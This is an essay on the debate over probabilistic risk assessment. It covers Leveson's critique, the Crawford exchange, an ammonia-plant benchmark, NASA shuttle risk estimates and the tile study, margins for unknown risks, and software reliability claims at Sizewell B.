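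For design and manufacturing errors, he relied on testing and on equipment qualification, which checks that equipment will work in accident conditions. He was encouraged by a Nuclear Regulatory Commission study which found that only 1% of the design violations plants reported in 1998 had some safety significance. But that figure describes the typical reported violation, so it is little evidence about the few dangerous ones that concern Leveson, including those nobody has noticed.

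Apostolakis thus concedes much of Leveson's argument about what PRA misses. Her main examples are software flaws, design errors and organizational decay, and he leaves all three largely out of the calculation.

His position also weakens the reply that a number is available. On his earlier view of probability, an analyst can state a degree of belief about a software fault, but in 2003 he praised analysts for holding back. The two positions are consistent, because an analyst can have a number but know too little for it to be worth using. But then being able to state a number doesn't answer Leveson's question of whether anyone should rely on it.

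### When PRA informs a decision and when it makes one

Apostolakis rejects Leveson's conclusion because he thinks responsible organizations never base decisions on PRA alone. He distinguishes risk-based decisions, which are determined by the calculated risk, from risk-informed decisions, which also consider traditional requirements such as backup equipment, safety margins and defense in depth (several layers of protection). A PRA that omits software failures therefore doesn't leave the system unprotected against them, because the software testing requirements still apply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took this position in 1995, when it called for more use of PRA but only as a complement to its traditional approach. Apostolakis acknowledged that no formal method existed for combining the two, so the result depends on the decision-maker's judgment.

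How much protection this gives depends on what the PRA is for. Apostolakis describes three phases in an industry's use of it:

- Safety engineers are skeptical.
- They accept its bad news, in the form of failure modes they had missed, and add protection.
- They accept its good news too, and relax requirements that seem to contribute little to safety.

He dated the start of the last phase in American nuclear regulation to 1998, about 25 years after the Reactor Safety Study. He thought NASA was still in the skeptical phase.

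An incomplete PRA does little harm when engineers use it to add protection. The Tooele airlock is safer with a vent, whatever else the analysts missed. Using a PRA to relax a requirement is more dangerous, because the requirement may guard against something the model leaves out. Suppose a rule requires a second, independent sensor for the position of the main valve on the pressure tank from the first section. If analysts assume in the fault tree that the indicator lamp is right, the sensor appears to do nothing, and they could recommend dropping it. But a 5% degree of belief that the lamp is wrong more than doubled the expected rupture rate, and a sensor that exposed the error would remove almost all of that increase. In this case Leveson's hazard is a reason to include a rough number, because leaving it out amounts to assuming that its probability is zero.

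### Crawford and his critics

An exchange in the *Journal of System Safety* came closer to Leveson's own objection. Jack Crawford, a retired British Army colonel who had worked on weapon safety for 17 years, quoted her 1995 book *Safeware* in an article. The quotation was about how analysts ignore management errors because they can't measure them, even though such errors may matter more than what they can measure. Vesely, Fragola and Stamatelatos (2002), two consultants and a NASA headquarters employee, replied to Crawford in *From Our Readers*. They did not name Leveson, but they did respond to this point.

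Crawford's most damaging example was an electromechanical device for a weapon. Its designers had predicted about nine failures in a billion operating hours. In a test of four devices, two failures occurred within the first hour of combined running time, in two different ways that the analysis had not considered. If the prediction had been right, the chance of this was roughly 1 in 24 quadrillion. He also cited the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996, after its chance of a successful mission had been estimated at 98.5%. This is much weaker evidence, since events with a 1.5% chance do sometimes happen. Vesely and colleagues objected that a single failure generally gives an analyst no statistical information about causes. That is a fair objection for the rocket, but it doesn't account for the device's two failures within an hour.

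Their main answer distinguishes two kinds of failure. A system fails to operate when too few of its components run. It fails to function when all its components run but it doesn't do its job, as when an air conditioner runs without cooling the control room. They agreed that most PRAs model only failure to operate, but denied that the method requires this. They wrote that many nuclear PRAs include the response times of operators and safety systems, steam in the pumps, and the forces on a valve closing against the flow during an accident. To model these effects, the analyst has to collect performance requirements and test measurements, and calculate quantities such as temperature and pressure instead of treating each part as either working or broken.

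This partly answers Leveson's first premise. Analysts can include in a PRA some accidents that involve no component failure, at least when they know what the system has to achieve. The Mars Polar Lander is a harder case because its software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. An analyst who used those requirements as the standard would have concluded that the touchdown logic was functioning.

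The defenders also accepted that the usual kind of PRA applies only to a system that has already been working, or to a copy of one. For a new system, they said, analysts must make clear which failures they have modeled, and if they don't, the fault is in their communication, not the method. But this limit restricts the usual kind of PRA to systems with a relevant record, where Leveson's complaint about past data is weakest.

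Vesely and colleagues had a stronger answer on shared causes of failure. Crawford had dismissed the usual correction, the beta factor, as arbitrary, but they pointed out that analysts estimate these factors from databases of actual shared failures. A beta factor is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also affects its duplicates. If two valves each stick with probability 0.01 and fail independently, both stick with probability 0.0001. If a tenth of each valve's failures come from a shared cause, the probability that both stick is at least 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, ten times higher. Data on shared failures can correct the assumption of independence that Leveson criticized in the Bhopal case, if the data come from plants with similar conditions.

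They argued that failure rates taken from the plant itself implicitly include the effects of management. This argument has some merit. If the tank's main valve has stuck once in 100 monthly tests, the estimate of 0.01 already reflects how well this plant's managers look after it.

However, an estimate based on the whole test record changes slowly. Suppose maintenance gets worse and the valve starts to stick one time in ten. After another year the analyst should expect about 2.2 failures in 112 tests, which gives an estimate of 0.02, a fifth of the true value. If the managers cancel the tests to save money, no new data arrive and the estimate stays at 0.01. An analyst could give recent tests more weight, but only after suspecting a change. When a similar point was raised about complacency, Vesely and colleagues replied that the PRA's assumptions would then no longer hold, and that the Nuclear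 Regulatory Commission checks plants for this. So people have to find other ways to notice the decay Leveson worries about before they can correct the PRA.

The two sides mostly agreed on what PRA is good for. Crawford wanted to keep it for comparing designs and finding weak points, and would have dropped only the probabilistic part, unless someone could justify it. Vesely and colleagues agreed that the explanation accompanying a result is at least as important as the number. They added that PRA ranks the contributors to risk more reliably than it estimates total risk.

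### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) believe that PRA probably makes systems safer when people do it well, but they could not show it. They searched for studies that tested PRA and found very few, and none that tested whether it improves safety more than a similar analysis without numbers. Practitioners see benefits, but they have no comparison group. Apostolakis's three cases also lack one, because the traditional analyses he compares with PRA came earlier and used different methods. A better search for hazards could therefore explain some of the gains.

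Rae and colleagues did reject the claim that an assessment's total is accurate enough to compare with a safety target. A method can't be accurate unless different people using it on the same system get similar answers. In benchmark exercises at chemical plants, teams' estimates differed by as much as a factor of a million, and factors of more than a thousand were common.

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes one of these exercises in detail. Seven teams from six European countries analyzed the same ammonia storage plant, which had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurized tanks, and connections for ships, trucks and a pipeline. Six teams estimated frequencies, while the seventh used no probabilities. After the first round, the six agreed on facts such as pipe lengths and the number of deliveries,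 then calculated again. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest.

| Event | First round | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Connection between truck and unloading arm fails | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Ten-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| Connection between ship and unloading arm fails | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck tank ruptures catastrophically | 150 | 3,100 |

For the ten-inch pipe, the teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 meters and disagreed about how much of the year it was in use. Because these assumptions were explicit, the teams could find and remove almost all of the disagreement. Lauridsen and colleagues report that most of the remaining spreads were one to two orders of magnitude, although the spreads in the last two rows of the table are wider. The spread for the truck tank grew because one team's second estimate was more than 600 times its first.

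For the truck connection, one team divided the event into a mechanical rupture, a truck moving by accident, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. It found published data only for the rupture and had to guess the rest. Those guesses dominated its second estimate, which was 350 times the next highest. Lauridsen and colleagues treat this estimate as an overly pessimistic outlier, and they may be right. But this team explicitly tried to include human mistakes, while the others relied more on general failure rates. The others may have agreed more closely partly because they did not try to estimate those mistakes separately.

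Removing the probabilities would not have made the results agree, because the physical estimates varied too. For ammonia escaping from a ship's tank, estimates of the distance at which the gas would still kill 1% of people ranged from 185 to 3,100 meters. Two decades later, HSE (2022), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still found that the concentrations predicted by one group of gas dispersion models differed by a factor of 10 to 100.

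The rankings varied less between teams than the totals did, as Vesely and colleagues would have expected. According to Lauridsen and colleagues, all six teams that estimated frequencies ranked the catastrophic rupture of a truck tank as the least likely of the shared scenarios. Four of the six ranked the ship connection scenario as the most likely. The other two gave it a frequency at least 500 times below the highest estimate and ranked a broken pipe as the most likely, so they would have given the plant's owner different advice.

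The seventh team had counted how many independent failures each accident would require. By that measure, the ship connection was among the least likely accidents and the truck tank among the most likely, the reverse of the usual order among the other teams. Counting failures treats a barrier that almost never fails the same as one that often does. The reversal is good evidence that quantifying likelihoods changes a ranking, and some evidence that it improves the ranking. It doesn't prove an improvement, because the six teams drew on some of the same published data and nobody knows the true order. The exercise also excluded any detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, so it tested PRA mainly on the hazards PRA handles best.

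### Finding a hazard and ranking it

The benchmark suggests that analysts don't need probabilities to find the main hazards. All seven teams found the most important ones, though some worked down from the accident to its causes, some worked up from individual deviations, and others used checklists. Any careful search for hazards could bring several of the benefits that Apostolakis claims for PRA, including a better view of how parts and people interact and a shared picture for engineers and social scientists.

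STPA could plausibly have found the danger in the Tooele airlock, since an action that lasts too long, such as an operator keeping an item in the airlock, can count as an unsafe control action. But it could not have shown that this scenario dominated the risk to workers, corrected the experts' belief about core damage, or reduced the shuttle's 106 critical items to a much shorter list. Those results required at least a rough estimate of likelihood.

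Whether STPA would find more of the design and organizational hazards is a separate question. Rae and colleagues cite Suokas and Pyy, who compared hazard analyses of chemical plants with the accidents and incidents of the following years. The analysts had done best with physical failures and worst with management and design problems. This result fits Leveson's criticism, but Rae and colleagues warn that many of the flaws they list are probably just as common in assessments without numbers.

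Apostolakis relies on peer review to catch such gaps, and reviewers sometimes do. In four of the nine published reviews of risk assessments that Rae and colleagues examined, the reviewers had complained that organizational failures were missing. One of the four was a review of the Reactor Safety Study. But there is little evidence on how much reviewers miss. The York researchers had themselves come across an estimate of 10⁻⁷² for the failure of a containment system, which came from assuming that twelve bolts would fail independently. A failure probability of one in a million for each bolt would give that figure.

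People can also find a hazard and then dismiss it as too improbable. Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, write that a considerable number of major accidents followed scenarios that people had earlier excluded as improbable. The Fukushima plant was designed for a tsunami of 5.7 meters, although modeling had suggested that one of 15.7 meters was credible. The wave that caused the accident was about 14 meters high. Someone had found the hazard, but others didn't take it seriously enough. Pasman and Rogers think that such decisions are usually driven by the cost of protection and the wide uncertainty about the probability. Managers can dismiss a warning that would be expensive to act on, whether or not anyone has calculated the probability.

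A direct test would be to have several teams analyze the same design, some using PRA and some using STPA, and compare what they find. Rae and colleagues point to one possible measure, the number of distinct causal chains found with each method. The teams would have to work under controlled conditions to separate the effect of the method from that of the teams' skill.

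## Management failures and missing scenarios in the space shuttle estimates

NASA flew its space shuttles 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two of them, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, each with a crew of seven. That is one loss in about 68 flights. Analysts repeatedly estimated the chance of such a loss during those years, so their estimates can be compared with the actual record. Management decisions contributed to both accidents, and some analysts had tried to include such decisions in a PRA before the second.

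Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, the Stanford risk analyst, led that effort. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) wrote *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* in response to people at NASA, not to Leveson. These critics thought Bayesian probability too "subjective" to support decisions, or would rather have spent the money for a PRA on strengthening the shuttle.

### From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 131

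NASA accepted PRA early in the Apollo program but lost interest when the results looked hopeless. The analysts had used deliberately pessimistic failure rates, so the calculated chance of a successful mission was far too low. A few years later, people at NASA made the opposite error, casually quoting failure probabilities of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million per flight, sometimes for one subsystem and sometimes for a whole mission.

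For the early shuttle studies, NASA required analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data. Those experts estimated the probability of a solid rocket booster failing at 1 in 100,000 per flight, without a formal analysis of the booster. Analysts who used such estimates calculated that NASA would lose a shuttle once in several thousand flights. A booster joint failed on the 25th flight, and the physicist Richard Feynman criticized the low estimates in an appendix to the official report on the *Challenger* accident.

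*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2016) collects most of the later figures in this table.

| Date | Who or what produced the estimate | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Company, from engineering judgment | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 1983 | R. K. Weatherwax, a consultant, with more use of data | about 1 in 35 |
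| 1989 | Independent study for the Galileo launch, ascent only | 1 in 78 |
| 1995 | SAIC, a contractor, covering all phases of flight | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full PRA models after *Columbia* | 1 in 90 to 1 in 61 |

The shuttle estimates made before the *Challenger* accident differ by more than three orders of magnitude. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* blames this spread on political pressure and a lack of hard data. NASA managers preferred to work from their list of critical items. When engineers reviewed that list after the accident, it grew from 2,369 to 4,686 items, too many to strengthen all at once.

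NASA had to pay for the Galileo study because the spacecraft carried plutonium. The analysts found a high chance of a shuttle accident but a low risk to the public from the plutonium, and the launch went ahead. The 1995 study had more influence on the shuttle program. Managers decided to use PRA to help choose safety improvements, and the head of NASA ordered an in-house version the following year.

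Paté-Cornell and Dillon give the 1995 result as a range from 1 in 230 to 1 in 76. This appears to be a 90% interval, because the National Academies' *Risk Management Strategy*, part of a 1997 review of debris hazards, gives 1 in 76 as the 95% value. The shuttle's final loss rate of 1 in 68 is slightly worse than the pessimistic end of that range. But if the true risk had been 1 in 131 on every flight, NASA would have had a 28% chance of losing at least two shuttles in 135 flights. At 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million.

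This comparison unfairly favors the 1995 study because its analysts already knew about *Challenger*. Only the 69 flights from 1995 onward are a fair test. One of them was lost, and if the risk per flight was 1 in 131, as the study estimated, the chance of at least one loss was 41%. The record is therefore consistent with the estimate, but one loss is too little data to distinguish it from an estimate twice as high.

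The booster figure is an awkward case for the reply that a degree of belief is always available. It was a degree of belief, and nobody has shown that it was incoherent, so a subjective Bayesian has to criticize it on other grounds, mainly that the experts ignored evidence. A National Research Council panel found that NASA had based its numbers almost entirely on subjective judgment, although it had relevant test data and engineering analyses. Kaplan later showed that a Bayesian analysis of near misses before *Challenger* could have given a much higher probability of failure. His analysis came after the accident, when it was easier to see which near misses deserved attention, but they were already on record before it.

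### Which tiles to inspect

The shuttle's black tiles protected its underside from the heat of re-entry. After several flights came back with damaged tiles, NASA commissioned Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck to study the danger. In *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (1994), they divided the orbiter's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for each:

- A tile comes off, because debris hits it or because its bond is poor.
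- Neighboring tiles come off once the first has gone.
- Heat burns through the aluminum skin, given the size of the bare patch.
- A critical system under the skin fails after the burn-through.

The zones matter because the four probabilities vary differently across the surface. Debris tends to hit some areas, the heat is worst in others, and the most important equipment lies under still others. Some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest areas.

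In an illustrative zone of 1,000 tiles, each tile has a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming off during a flight, so the chance of a first loss is about 0.01. Nine times out of ten, only that tile comes off, and the skin burns through with probability 0.05. Otherwise, neighboring tiles come off too, and the probability of burn-through is 0.5. The overall chance of burn-through after a first loss is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095, and more than half of it comes from the rarer case. If a burn-through destroys a critical system half the time, the zone contributes 0.01 × 0.095 × 0.5, or about 0.0005, to the risk per flight. An identical zone above less important equipment, where a burn-through destroys a critical system with probability 0.02, contributes a twenty-fifth as much.

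Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck found that 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the tile risk, so on average a tile in that group carried about 32 times the risk of a tile outside it. An inspector with limited time before a launch could use this result even if the estimate of total risk was off by a factor of three. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck recommended checking the bonds of the most critical tiles and reinforcing the insulation on the external tank and boosters that might come loose and hit those tiles. They calculated that such measures could cut the risk from tile failure by about 70%. Since the black tiles accounted for only about a tenth of the shuttle's total risk, that would have lowered the total by about 7%.

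Only two tiles had failed in flight by then. Debris, probably insulation from the tank, had hit one, and the other had a weak bond. The study therefore covered how technicians might weaken a bond, such as by failing to center a tile in its cavity or letting the adhesive dry before pressing the tile into place. In a companion paper on organizational factors, the two analysts looked for causes of such mistakes, including time pressure and turnover among the technicians. The analysts could connect these organizational hazards to a physical part with a known function.

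### From management to action to loss

Paté-Cornell and Dean Murphy later turned this reasoning into a general method called SAM, for system, action and management. In its simplest form it needs one equation:

P(loss | M) = Σₐ P(a | M) × P(loss | a)

M is a management condition, such as a tight schedule, and *a* is an action a person may take. For each action, the analyst multiplies the chance of that action under M by the chance of a loss given the action, then adds the results.

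Here is an illustrative version for one tile. A technician under a normal schedule lets the bond dry too early one time in 1,000, and under a tight schedule one time in 100. A good bond fails in flight with probability 0.000001 and a dried-out one with probability 0.001. The chance of losing the tile is:

- 0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.001, or about 2 in a million, under the normal schedule
- 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million, under the tight one

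The schedule makes the tile more than five times as likely to come off, even though the tile and adhesive are the same. This is a good example of how probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can account for management.

The method can also represent how one bad management condition weakens several protections together, as Leveson describes at Bhopal. Suppose each of two safeguards fails 10% of the time under good management and 50% under bad, and the analyst considers the two conditions equally likely. The chance that both safeguards fail is then 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.13, compared with 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if the failures were independent.

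But the equation starts from a known management condition. To forecast a loss, an analyst must also estimate how likely the schedule is to tighten, and when. Leveson's premise about drift concerns that probability. The analyst must also identify the relevant actions and judge how much a tight schedule changes their frequency. Records of finished work rarely separate these factors.

Other methods deal with parts of the problem. Apostolakis doubted in 2003 that PRA would include safety culture any time soon, but in the early 1990s he had helped develop the Work Process Analysis Model (WPAM) with Keith Davoudian and Jya-Syin Wu. In WPAM, an analyst breaks a plant's work into tasks, rates the organization on factors such as communication and training, and uses the ratings to adjust the chance that one weakness affects several components. Zahra Mohaghegh, Reza Kazemi and Ali Mosleh (2009) combined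 fault trees with a simulation of how an organization changes over time. Their method comes closer to modeling drift but requires estimating many more relationships.

In 2000 Paté-Cornell served on a panel that reviewed NASA's own shuttle PRA and found no analysis of process errors such as the bonding mistakes. The analysts also seemed to assume that astronauts made no mistakes, except perhaps at landing. They had left out skillful rescues too, so nobody could say whether the omissions made the total risk estimate too high or too low.

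### A wing panel instead of a tile

In January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off *Columbia*'s external tank during launch. According to the accident board's findings, which Spaceflight Now published, the foam critically damaged the left wing's leading edge, which was covered in panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite. On re-entry, hot gas entered through the damage and destroyed the orbiter.

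The tile study's analysts had anticipated much of this. They had identified tank insulation as a source of debris, recommended work on it, and traced how a hit on the heat shield could lead to burn-through and the loss of the vehicle. Two years before the accident, Paté-Cornell and Dillon warned that NASA managed the tank at Marshall Space Flight Center but the tiles at Kennedy Space Center. Nobody had connected the tank and tile problems until a chemical analysis of the cavity left by a missing tile. Paté-Cornell and Dillon wanted a top-down model of the whole shuttle so that analysts would not miss such links.

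The study covered the black tiles but not the wing panel. Soon after the accident, when the foam seemed to have hit the underside of the wing, Paté-Cornell was still thinking about tiles. She told Stanford Magazine, in *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster*, that they would have held "provided they had been well bonded". That may have been true, but it did not apply to the panel. It is also hard to say whether the accident would have been prevented if NASA had followed the 1994 advice, because that advice concerned insulation that could hit the critical tiles.

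By 1997 other engineers at NASA and Boeing had identified the leading edge, along with the rest of the wing and its control surfaces, as the areas where meteoroids and orbital debris posed the highest risk. They had also worked out how large a hole the structure could survive during re-entry. The steps of the *Columbia* accident were therefore available in separate analyses, one of foam hitting tiles and one of space debris hitting wing panels, but neither covered foam hitting a wing panel.

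The 1995 PRA could not connect them because its analysts had left out most meteoroid and debris strikes. The National Academies' reviewers showed how much a known omission could matter. NASA accepted a debris risk of up to 1 in 200 per mission. Adding this to the PRA's mean estimate of 1 in 131 gives 0.0076 + 0.005 = 0.0126, or about 1 in 79. The news report *Debris is Shuttle's Biggest Threat* describes a preliminary NASA assessment after *Columbia* that attributed about half of the catastrophic risk to space debris.

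*Columbia* is therefore evidence that the shuttle PRAs were incomplete, though the accident could have been imagined beforehand. Benjamin and colleagues classify both shuttle accidents as underappreciated rather than unknown. Engineers knew that cold could make the booster seals fail and that foam could damage the orbiter, but they underestimated both dangers, largely because earlier flights had succeeded. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) similarly wrote in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that NASA had known about the foam shedding for two decades but had neither fully understood it nor stopped it.

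A simple Bayesian check would have shown that the shuttle's record with foam was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. *Columbia* was on the 113th shuttle flight, and foam had not caused a loss on any of the previous 112. Someone who began by treating all possible loss rates as equally likely would, after those 112 flights, still put the chance of a loss from foam on the next one at 1 in 114. To believe in a much smaller risk, that person would have needed strong evidence about the physics, but the board found that NASA's tools for predicting debris damage, including a model called Crater, were inadequate for the purpose.

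NASA probably would not have heeded such a calculation. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff frequently accepted critical risks with no qualitative or quantitative support. Dulac and colleagues report that the shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers at any time, each allowing it to fly with a problem that engineers had not fully resolved. Before the accident, staff received screensavers counting down to a launch for the International Space Station, which Dulac and colleagues cite as pressure to put the schedule first. They also acknowledge that it is hard to choose among so many open problems. The tile study's ranking was most useful for making that choice.

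In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) offers a modest version of the hidden-judgment reply, arguing that anyone who ignores a rare but grave event should at least make that decision explicitly. Her argument fits this history well. The debris omission in the 1995 PRA was explicit enough for outside reviewers to find it and calculate its effect. No comparable calculation existed for foam and the wing panel.

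NASA could also misjudge a hazard it was paying attention to. On the first flight after *Columbia*, another large piece of foam came off the tank, from a part that NASA had not ranked among the mission's top risks, but it missed the orbiter. SpaceNews quoted the program manager, Wayne Hale, as saying, "Our mistake was that we thought we understood the mechanism for foam loss."

### A multiplier for missed risk

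An analyst can also estimate how much risk a PRA usually leaves out and add an allowance for it to the total. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside group, asked for such an allowance in its 2014 report. It warned that the true risk of NASA's new Space Launch System and Orion capsule might be much higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights. Benjamin and colleagues, writing for NASA and not in reply to Leveson, suggested how large the allowance should be.

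Their margin is a multiple of the calculated risk and is added to it, so a margin of four makes the total risk five times the PRA result. If NASA would tolerate one loss in 100 flights from all causes, the PRA for such a system would have to show no more than 1 in 500.

The main evidence comes from later shuttle PRA models, which analysts used to estimate the risk at each earlier launch. They calculated that the first flight had a 1 in 12 chance of killing the crew. Benjamin and colleagues then removed what engineers had learned from the two accidents, to approximate what a careful PRA would have shown at the time. The full risk was about five times this approximation just before *Challenger* and about three times by the 87th flight.

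These ratios depend on a risk figure reconstructed in hindsight. If the risk had been 1 in 12 on each of the 24 flights before *Challenger*, the chance of completing all of them safely would have been 12%. That could have happened, but the hindsight figure may also be too high.

The other evidence is rougher. Among 19 families of launch vehicles, about 28% of early launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. Few of these programs had a PRA, so the analysts had to infer the "known" risk from how failure rates fell over time. For reactors, they compared the observed rate of three accidents in 15,080 reactor-years with the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and found the observed rate was four times higher. They counted Fukushima as one accident, and counting its three melted reactors separately would raise the ratio to between six and seven.

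They turned this experience into guidelines:

| Margin, as a multiple of calculated risk | Conditions | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk no longer falling | Mature rockets |
| About 1 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management, familiar technology | Delta |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least equal to safety, fairly hierarchical management | Atlas |
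| About 2 | Significant time pressure and demanding technology, but safety first and inclusive management | Shuttle, had it started with the post-*Columbia* reforms |
| About 4 | Significant time pressure and demanding technology, with cost or schedule at least equal to safety and fairly hierarchical management | Shuttle as NASA flew it |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, highly hierarchical management, new technology | Soviet Molniya and Soyuz |

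The two shuttle rows quantify an organizational hazard, which is much more specific than calling an organization's culture poor. Technology and time pressure are the same in both rows, but priorities and management style differ. Worse management raises the total from three to five times the calculated risk, an increase of two thirds.

So few programs also provide weak support for these conclusions. Time pressure, new technology and hierarchical management often occurred together, so the data cannot show how much each contributed. The row for the better-managed shuttle describes a hypothetical program, based on a calculation of what the reforms would have done. In the Delta row, Benjamin and colleagues recommend a margin of about one, although they found that Delta's initial risk was about equal to its known risk, which implies a margin of zero. The larger margin may be sensible caution, but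 it reflects their judgment as well as the data.

Writing about American reactor regulation rather than the shuttle, Wortman and Kee (2022) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety* that any number for undiscovered failures would be meaningless. In their view, the information engineers have today does not include the time at which an undiscovered failure appears, so no probability based on that information can cover it. They conclude that PRA always gives optimistic results.

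This argument fails mathematically. The result of tomorrow's coin toss is not in today's information either, and it still has a probability of one half. In the formal theory that Wortman and Kee use, a conditional probability exists for any event in the model, including events that nobody can yet observe. Their conclusion about optimism is also too strong, since analysts can overestimate the risks they list, as they did for Apollo. They are right, however, that an analyst cannot calculate the missing probability by adding up the probabilities of failures nobody has found.

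The margin avoids that difficulty because it concerns the loss of the vehicle from any cause. That loss is observable, so the margin also meets de Finetti's requirement for a probability. In this sense the margin quantifies the hazards, but only all of them together. It resembles Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, with evidence from past programs.

An engineer cannot use the margin to find an overlooked hazard, such as the wing panel damage that destroyed *Columbia*. Multiplying every scenario's probability by five does not change their ranking or add missing scenarios. The margin can show that a design needs more protection or more test flights, but not where the protection should go. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, proposed including unknown causes in the PRA model itself. The model would then show that its list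 of causes is incomplete, but it would not identify the missing ones.

Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, prefer to learn from experience as quickly as possible. Dezfuli, a NASA safety official, had helped write the margin proposal. They recommend defining in advance how a system should behave and investigating every departure, including those that look harmless. Such warnings preceded both shuttle accidents. Youngblood and Dezfuli also point out that a failure record reflects the whole organization without anyone having to model it. However, such a record only weakly predicts how a first flight will go, and a new crewed system may not fly many times before the decision matters.

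They also doubt that a PRA becomes accurate once a system is mature, because engineers may introduce a new failure while fixing an old one. The shuttle had already flown more than 90 times when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, in response to a federal directive. More debris began hitting the orbiter, and the risk of losing a crew rose by about 80%, according to the later reconstruction. A margin that shrinks with each successful flight would have been shrinking while the risk rose.

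Someone must also decide which row of the table describes the organization. In its first briefings to the *Columbia* board, NASA described a cautious culture in which any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The board found that this did not reflect reality. The shuttle would have needed a margin of about two by NASA's description, but about four by the board's.

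## The probability that safety software has no dangerous design fault

Leveson argued in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019) that software is pure design and does not wear out, so redundancy does not protect against its faults. If one relief valve sticks, a second of the same make will probably still open, but two copies of a faulty program will get the same inputs and make the same mistake.

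Some people have concluded that software can't have a probability of failure. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall software experts saying around 1980 that reliability was a meaningless idea because programs fail systematically. The paper was a reply to these experts, not to Leveson. The five researchers worked at City University in London, and one of them, Bev Littlewood, has spent decades on the statistics of software failure.

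Bayesian defenders of quantification answer that "systematic" only means repeatable. Suppose a program that should shut down a reactor mishandles one combination of pressure and temperature. It will fail every time that combination occurs and never otherwise, but nobody knows in advance which combination it is or when it will occur. If it occurs on 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the safety system has to act), the program's probability of failure on demand is 0.001. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli accepted this too in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), although they were skeptical about measuring such probabilities.

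The probability that the program contains a fault is a degree of belief, like the engineer's 5% for the lamp circuit. Littlewood's group calls software "perfect" if it will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. De Finetti might have objected that nobody could ever collect on a bet that a program is perfect, because a dangerous failure would disprove it but no finite run could prove it. People could settle a bet that the program will finish its working life without a dangerous failure, which is close enough to perfection for most decisions.

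### Two channels at Sizewell B

Littlewood began thinking about software perfection while British regulators were licensing the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. The reactor's main protection system ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that the software had no faults. Either this system or a much simpler, hard-wired one could shut the reactor down. The original requirement allowed the software to fail on 1 demand in 10,000, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. After reviewing the whole plant, including the hard-wired system, the regulators accepted 1 in 1,000. They were relying on a probability of software failure, the kind of figure that Apostolakis later praised analysts for not assigning. Extensive testing after licensing supported the relaxed figure.

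Multiplying the failure probabilities of two complicated programs gives the wrong probability that both fail together, even if separate teams wrote them, because both teams tend to get the difficult demands wrong. Suppose 1 demand in 100 is difficult, and each program fails on a tenth of the difficult demands and on none of the others. Each program then fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and multiplying gives one joint failure in a million demands. But both programs fail on a difficult demand with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they fail together on 1 demand in 10,000. That is a hundred times worse than multiplying suggests, though still ten times better than either program alone. In Leveson's own experiments with John Knight, separately written versions brought considerable benefits on average, so her remark about redundancy is right for copies but too strong for versions that differ.

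Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, which grew out of the Sizewell problem, avoid the difficulty by making a different kind of claim about each channel. Channel A is complicated, and they ask how often it fails. Channel B is simple, and they ask whether it is perfect. If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the argument runs like this:

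1. The system fails on a demand only if A and B both fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so a system failure requires that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. An imperfect B might still catch many of A's failures, but Littlewood and Rushby assume that it catches none.
4. Imperfection is a fixed fact about B and is the same on every demand. Learning that B is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on this one, and the assessor can multiply the two probabilities.
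5. The system fails on at most 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 of demands, or 1 in 100,000.

The fourth step, the independence assumption, is much easier to accept than independence between two failures, but it holds only if the assessor knows both probabilities. In practice the assessor has only beliefs about them, which are usually linked. If A fails in testing, for example, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the plant, which would lower confidence in B too.

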